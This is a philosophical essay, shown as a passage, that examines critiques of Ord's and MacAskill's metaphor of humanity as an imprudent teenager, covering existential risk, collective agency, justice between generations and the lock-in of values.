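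In a 2020 paper on economic growth, Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a different reason for optimism. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad objects that danger in this model comes from consumption, as it does with pollution, while the risks that most worry Ord come from new technology. Thorstad is also unpersuaded that wisdom will catch up with power. People may well become wiser, but they would have to do so soon and by enough to cut the risk more than a thousandfold.

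An AGI that could keep one set of values in power for millions of years could also prevent wars and stop anyone from releasing an engineered plague. But humanity would then be safe under whatever values it had at the time, and might never get its long reflection. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Fast AI progress since then has weakened that objection, but it does not show that a powerful AI would be a good guardian.

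Longtermists do not have to be certain that the risk will fall. If there is a one in ten chance of the steep fall described above, and the risk otherwise stays at one in six, humanity's expected future is still about 840 centuries long. To bring that down to about five centuries, Thorstad would have to show that the fall is extremely unlikely, and the weakness of the arguments for it is not enough to show that.

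## Objections to treating humanity as one person who grows up

Thorstad questions how long the teenager is likely to live. Other critics doubt that humanity is enough like a person for the comparison to work, a problem Ord raised himself. In his World Economic Forum article, just before comparing humanity to an adolescent, Ord admits that taking humanity's point of view can feel unnatural because humanity "is not a coherent agent". People disagree deeply about what to do, compete constantly, and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. He replies that all collective agents are like this, yet people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. For him, such talk is a way to ask what people could achieve together and what responsibilities they share.

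Treating humanity as one person works better for interests than for decisions. A village can have an interest in a flood wall even if it has no council to build one, and humanity can likewise have an interest in avoiding extinction. But imprudence is a fault in how someone decides, and nobody can decide for humanity as a whole the way a board decides for a company or a government for a country. Calling humanity imprudent may therefore be a mistake, like blaming the village for not building the wall when it has no council.

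### Can a civilisation be prudent?

Sandberg, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, tries to close this gap in his 2025 paper, which discusses the metaphor directly and mostly defends it. He begins with the passage of *The Precipice* in which Ord calls humanity "a group agent, comprising all of us over all time" and describes its lasting strengths and weaknesses as civilisational virtues and vices. Ord leaves open whether these traits matter morally in themselves or are only useful for diagnosing what is wrong. Sandberg argues that a civilisation could really have these virtues and vices.

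A group can have a virtue in two ways. On a summative account, it has the virtue because its members do, as Plato's ideal state is wise because its rulers are wise. On a non-summative account, the virtue depends on how the group works, and the members may lack it. Individual scientists are biased and make mistakes, but Sandberg points out that the scientific community has routines for weeding out errors, so it can be more reliable than its members. A group can also have a vice that its members lack. Each country may arm itself for sensible reasons, for example, and leave all of them in more danger. Ord's comparison of humanity to an adolescent depends on the non-summative account, because most people are adults who look after their own futures reasonably well.

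However, a group needs more than good results to be virtuous. On the philosopher Miranda Fricker's account, which Sandberg draws on, its members must commit themselves to a good end because it is good, and must reliably achieve it. A market fails this test because self-interested traders may make a whole society richer without intending to. Environmental protection does better, since scientists noticed the dangers, activists publicised them, and governments and international bodies debated them and responded with laws and treaties.

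Sandberg sets several conditions for a civilisation to have virtues. It must be able to act collectively, which takes rational deliberation and practical wisdom. It must learn its good traits, and it must have been possible for it not to learn them. On an Aristotelian view, it must also aim at some idea of its own flourishing. It does not have to be conscious, just as a company can be callous about the environment without feeling anything.

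To deserve praise or blame, humanity must also have some choice about what it does. On some theories of history it has none, because large-scale events follow laws that no one controls, much as the pressure of a gas follows a simple law however its molecules bounce around. Sandberg answers with the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that history depends on new ideas, and nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. Small groups also sometimes reshape the world's institutions, as the delegates at Bretton Woods did in 1944 when they set up the International Monetary Fund. This is a good reason to doubt that history follows fixed laws, but events can be unpredictable without being under humanity's control.

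The case is weakest for humanity as it is now. Sandberg concedes that humanity has little autonomy as a group, because independent states answer to no higher authority. He takes agreements such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as a sign that it could gain more. He also relies on Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that virtues help people achieve the goods internal to a practice, and suggests that a civilisation's practices include holding itself together. But MacIntyre's practices belong to a particular society and its history, and a global civilisation has no wider society around it. Sandberg admits that the analogy is imperfect here.

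If he is right about the present, humanity is not yet an imprudent teenager. A teenager can already make decisions, even if she makes bad ones, whereas humanity would first have to become able to decide. Sandberg thinks a civilisation cannot have the virtue of temperance because it feels no pleasure or pain. If so, it presumably cannot be a thrill-seeker like the teenager either. These objections do not undermine Ord's more modest suggestion, because people can describe a lasting pattern of neglect, and look for its causes in elections and treaties, without supposing that a single agent is responsible.

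### Who "we" are

Even as a diagnosis, the metaphor may wrongly attribute catastrophic threats to humanity as a whole. Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, blames them on "agents of doom". In Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he says nuclear weapons, climate change and AI come from a very small number of secretive, rich and powerful groups, including big tech and the fossil fuel industry, and that "this is not about all of humanity creating these threats". In Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025), he also connects the collapse of past societies with small elites who hoarded land and other resources.

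Kemp was discussing societal collapse, not MacAskill's teenager, but his argument is relevant to the metaphor. If a few groups create most of the danger, calling humanity reckless spreads the blame over billions of people who had no say. Most people would then be more like passengers of MacAskill's drunk driver, and they would need to stop the driver rather than become more mature themselves.

Kemp's claim fits nuclear weapons and advanced AI better than climate change. A few states own the warheads and a few companies build the most capable models, but billions of people burn fossil fuels, even if the companies that sell them have worked hard to keep people using them. Kemp also calls the corporations he blames "psychopathic", so he seems willing to attribute a character to a group, as Sandberg does, but disagrees with him about which group it fits.

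Treating humanity as a single "we" can obscure who is harmed as well as who is responsible. MacAskill says that warming of seven to ten degrees would do enormous harm to poor tropical countries, which have contributed least to the problem, and calls this a "colossal injustice". But he argues that such warming would probably not lead directly to the collapse of civilisation, because richer countries could adapt. In *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), Schliesser objects that the book's "we" often seems to refer to all of humanity but clearly leaves these victims out. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* adds that when longtermists add up wellbeing from a detached standpoint, they lose sight of the unjust histories that leave some groups more exposed to harm than others.

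Both criticisms apply to the teenager metaphor, though neither is about it. A teenager who breaks a leg and then lives happily for another sixty years has recovered, but people killed by a drought in one country do not recover when another country prospers for centuries. MacAskill can fairly reply that extinction is different because everyone alive would lose by it. The metaphor is therefore least misleading for extinction, and much more misleading for disasters that some people survive at other people's expense.

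### Prudence and other people

A teenager who gives up an evening to revise for an exam enjoys the benefit later, but if people today give something up for the people of 2300, somebody else benefits. Wolfendale criticises the metaphor on this point. He observes that the book's title is about what we owe to the future, but its opening exercise, in which the reader imagines living every human life, makes a duty to others look like a duty to oneself, as if self-interest were enough to justify it. The teenager metaphor extends the same reasoning.

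The philosopher John Rawls made a more general version of this objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One person can rationally accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Rawls argued that utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total wellbeing, apply this principle to a whole society and so fail to take seriously that its members are separate people.

If the teenager loses 10 units of wellbeing at seventeen and gains 15 at forty, she ends up 5 units better off. If one person loses 10 units today and another gains 15 in 2300, the total still rises by 5, but the first person is worse off and nothing in 2300 will compensate her. Rawls objected to this kind of reasoning half a century before MacAskill's book, so he was not responding to the metaphor itself. But he also criticised the utilitarian device of an ideal spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own, which is very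 close to MacAskill's opening exercise.

People could still owe something to later generations even if these objections are right. Rawls himself thought that justice requires each generation to save something for the next. MacAskill does not need the teenager metaphor to establish such a duty either, because his example of a hiker who clears up broken glass for the sake of a child, who is somebody else, already gives a moral reason to care about the future. The metaphor mostly conveys how much future there may be.

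In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a boy who takes up smoking and hardly cares that it may make him suffer fifty years later. The boy treats his older self rather like a stranger, and Parfit thought this made it easier to see his imprudence as morally wrong. If so, a reckless teenager and a reckless generation have similar faults. But a sacrifice for strangers still isn't an investment, because the people who make it get nothing back.

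Another difference is that the teenager will herself live with the result at forty, whichever career she picks. A large public decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so it eventually changes which people exist. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, imagines a policy that leads to the birth of Bob instead of Angela. The policy isn't better for Angela, who never exists, and Plant doubts that existing can be better for Bob than not existing. If he is right, present people cannot, strictly speaking, make the lives of far-future people go better. MacAskill answers that if Bob would be happier than Angela, the world is better with him in it, even though it is better for nobody in particular.

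Wolfendale thinks the opening exercise really serves to avoid this difficulty by replacing duties to many individuals with a single duty to make the best possible world. He prefers a duty not to harm future people, whoever they turn out to be. This duty rules out leaving glass on the trail and locking in bad values. It does not require us to ensure that there are future people, and he says voluntary extinction would be "a tragedy, but not a crime".

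The more longtermists ask people to give up, the more serious this problem is. MacAskill describes longtermism as "a supplement to commonsense morality, not a replacement for it", and says it does not justify violating people's rights, because free societies tend to do better in the long run and because liberty may matter for its own sake, even if his own moral theory says otherwise. Wolfendale finds these compromises "quite flimsy". He notes that in a 2021 paper with Hilary Greaves, MacAskill defended a stronger view, on which improving the long-term future is the most pressing priority. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* similarly describes longtermism as a claim about a person's "highest ethical duty". That description fits the 2021 paper better than the book, where MacAskill claims only that the long-term future is a key priority.

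On the book's weaker version of longtermism, helping future people would often benefit present people too. MacAskill's favourite example is clean energy, because air pollution from fossil fuels kills about 3.6 million people a year. Plant makes a similar point as a criticism: people already have good reasons to worry about pandemics, wars and AI, so he doubts that longtermism changes very much. But the interests of present and future people sometimes conflict. Sandberg mentions MacAskill's proposal to leave coal in the ground for later generations, which may make people alive today worse off. Unlike a patient person, the members of a patient civilisation often can't expect to be rewarded within their own lifetimes. The teenager's prudence therefore gives them no reason to leave the coal, and MacAskill has to rely on the hiker's duty to a stranger instead.

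### What kind of adult?

At the end of his review, Wolfendale returns to the teenager and asks what MacAskill expects her to grow into. Her biggest decision seems to be her choice of career. MacAskill has long given young people career advice, and once recommended jobs in finance to those who would give the money away. On this reading, humanity's career is to gather the resources for whatever turns out to be most worthwhile. Since MacAskill counts extra happy lives as a gain, that means having more descendants and settling them across space. Wolfendale compares this to giving up one's dreams and joining the family business. Before starting work, humanity takes "a gap year of sorts", the long reflection, to decide which values to lock in.

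Wolfendale prefers Immanuel Kant's older idea of maturity. Kant called enlightenment "man's emergence from his self-imposed immaturity", by which he meant that people should take responsibility for their own principles instead of leaving the thinking to others. As Wolfendale reads him, people never finish questioning their principles, and every generation may break with the beliefs of earlier ones. In his 1784 essay, Kant also argues that a church assembly could not bind itself and its successors to a fixed doctrine for ever, because no age has the right to stop the next one from extending its knowledge.

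From this Wolfendale concludes that the real danger of AGI is the lock-in of any values, even good ones. In his view, working out what makes life worth living is part of living well, so permanently settling the question would stunt humanity's development.

The argument is partly unfair to MacAskill, who advises real people to keep revising their career plans and gives humanity similar advice. Even Wolfendale credits him with wanting political experiments, free speech and free migration. Stein, whose review discusses the molten glass metaphor but not the teenager, calls the book, at its best, "an exercise in not knowing". Stein bases the book's plea for openness on respect for the autonomy of later generations, to which Kant would have little objection.

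But the two still disagree about whether there is a best society. MacAskill says the purpose of the long reflection is to work out "what the most flourishing society would be", which suggests that there is an answer and that people could one day stop looking. Wolfendale doubts that there is one, just as there is no best novel. But a generation that is free to reject every earlier orthodoxy is also free to reject open debate, so Wolfendale would need some permanent protection for it, as MacAskill does.

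Stein also accuses MacAskill of forgetting his own uncertainty. The book presents Open Philanthropy, a major longtermist funder, as one of the few organisations that paid for pandemic preparedness before COVID-19, with more than $100 million in grants since 2015. Stein, who has postgraduate training in the field, replies that researchers had been warning of a severe respiratory pandemic since the mid-1990s. President George W. Bush proposed a $7 billion preparedness plan in 2005, and CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemics, began in 2017 with $460 million. People who understood the danger had been working on it for about two decades, although Ord says that humanity has no guardian to warn it. If maturity means being open to correction, humanity also has to learn what such specialists already know.

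Someone also has to decide when humanity has grown up and what it should do next, whereas a real teenager chooses her own career. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), Schliesser complains that MacAskill never explains what gives him and other longtermists the authority to act as "the philosophical legislators of much of the future". He adds in his next post that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting lock-in came from conquest. Keeping options open partly answers the objection because it leaves more decisions to later people, but someone still has to decide which options are too dangerous to keep.

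Humanity would need far more coordination than it has now to make decisions the way a person does, but MacAskill, as Schliesser notes, is critical of the idea of a world government because he worries about moral uniformity. Sandberg thinks humanity could become autonomous without a single ruling body, since a person can have conflicting impulses and still run her own life. But a person can live only one life, and she usually has to choose a career before she knows how the others would have turned out. Different parts of humanity can try several ways of living at once and learn from one another's mistakes, as long as no mistake is fatal to everyone.
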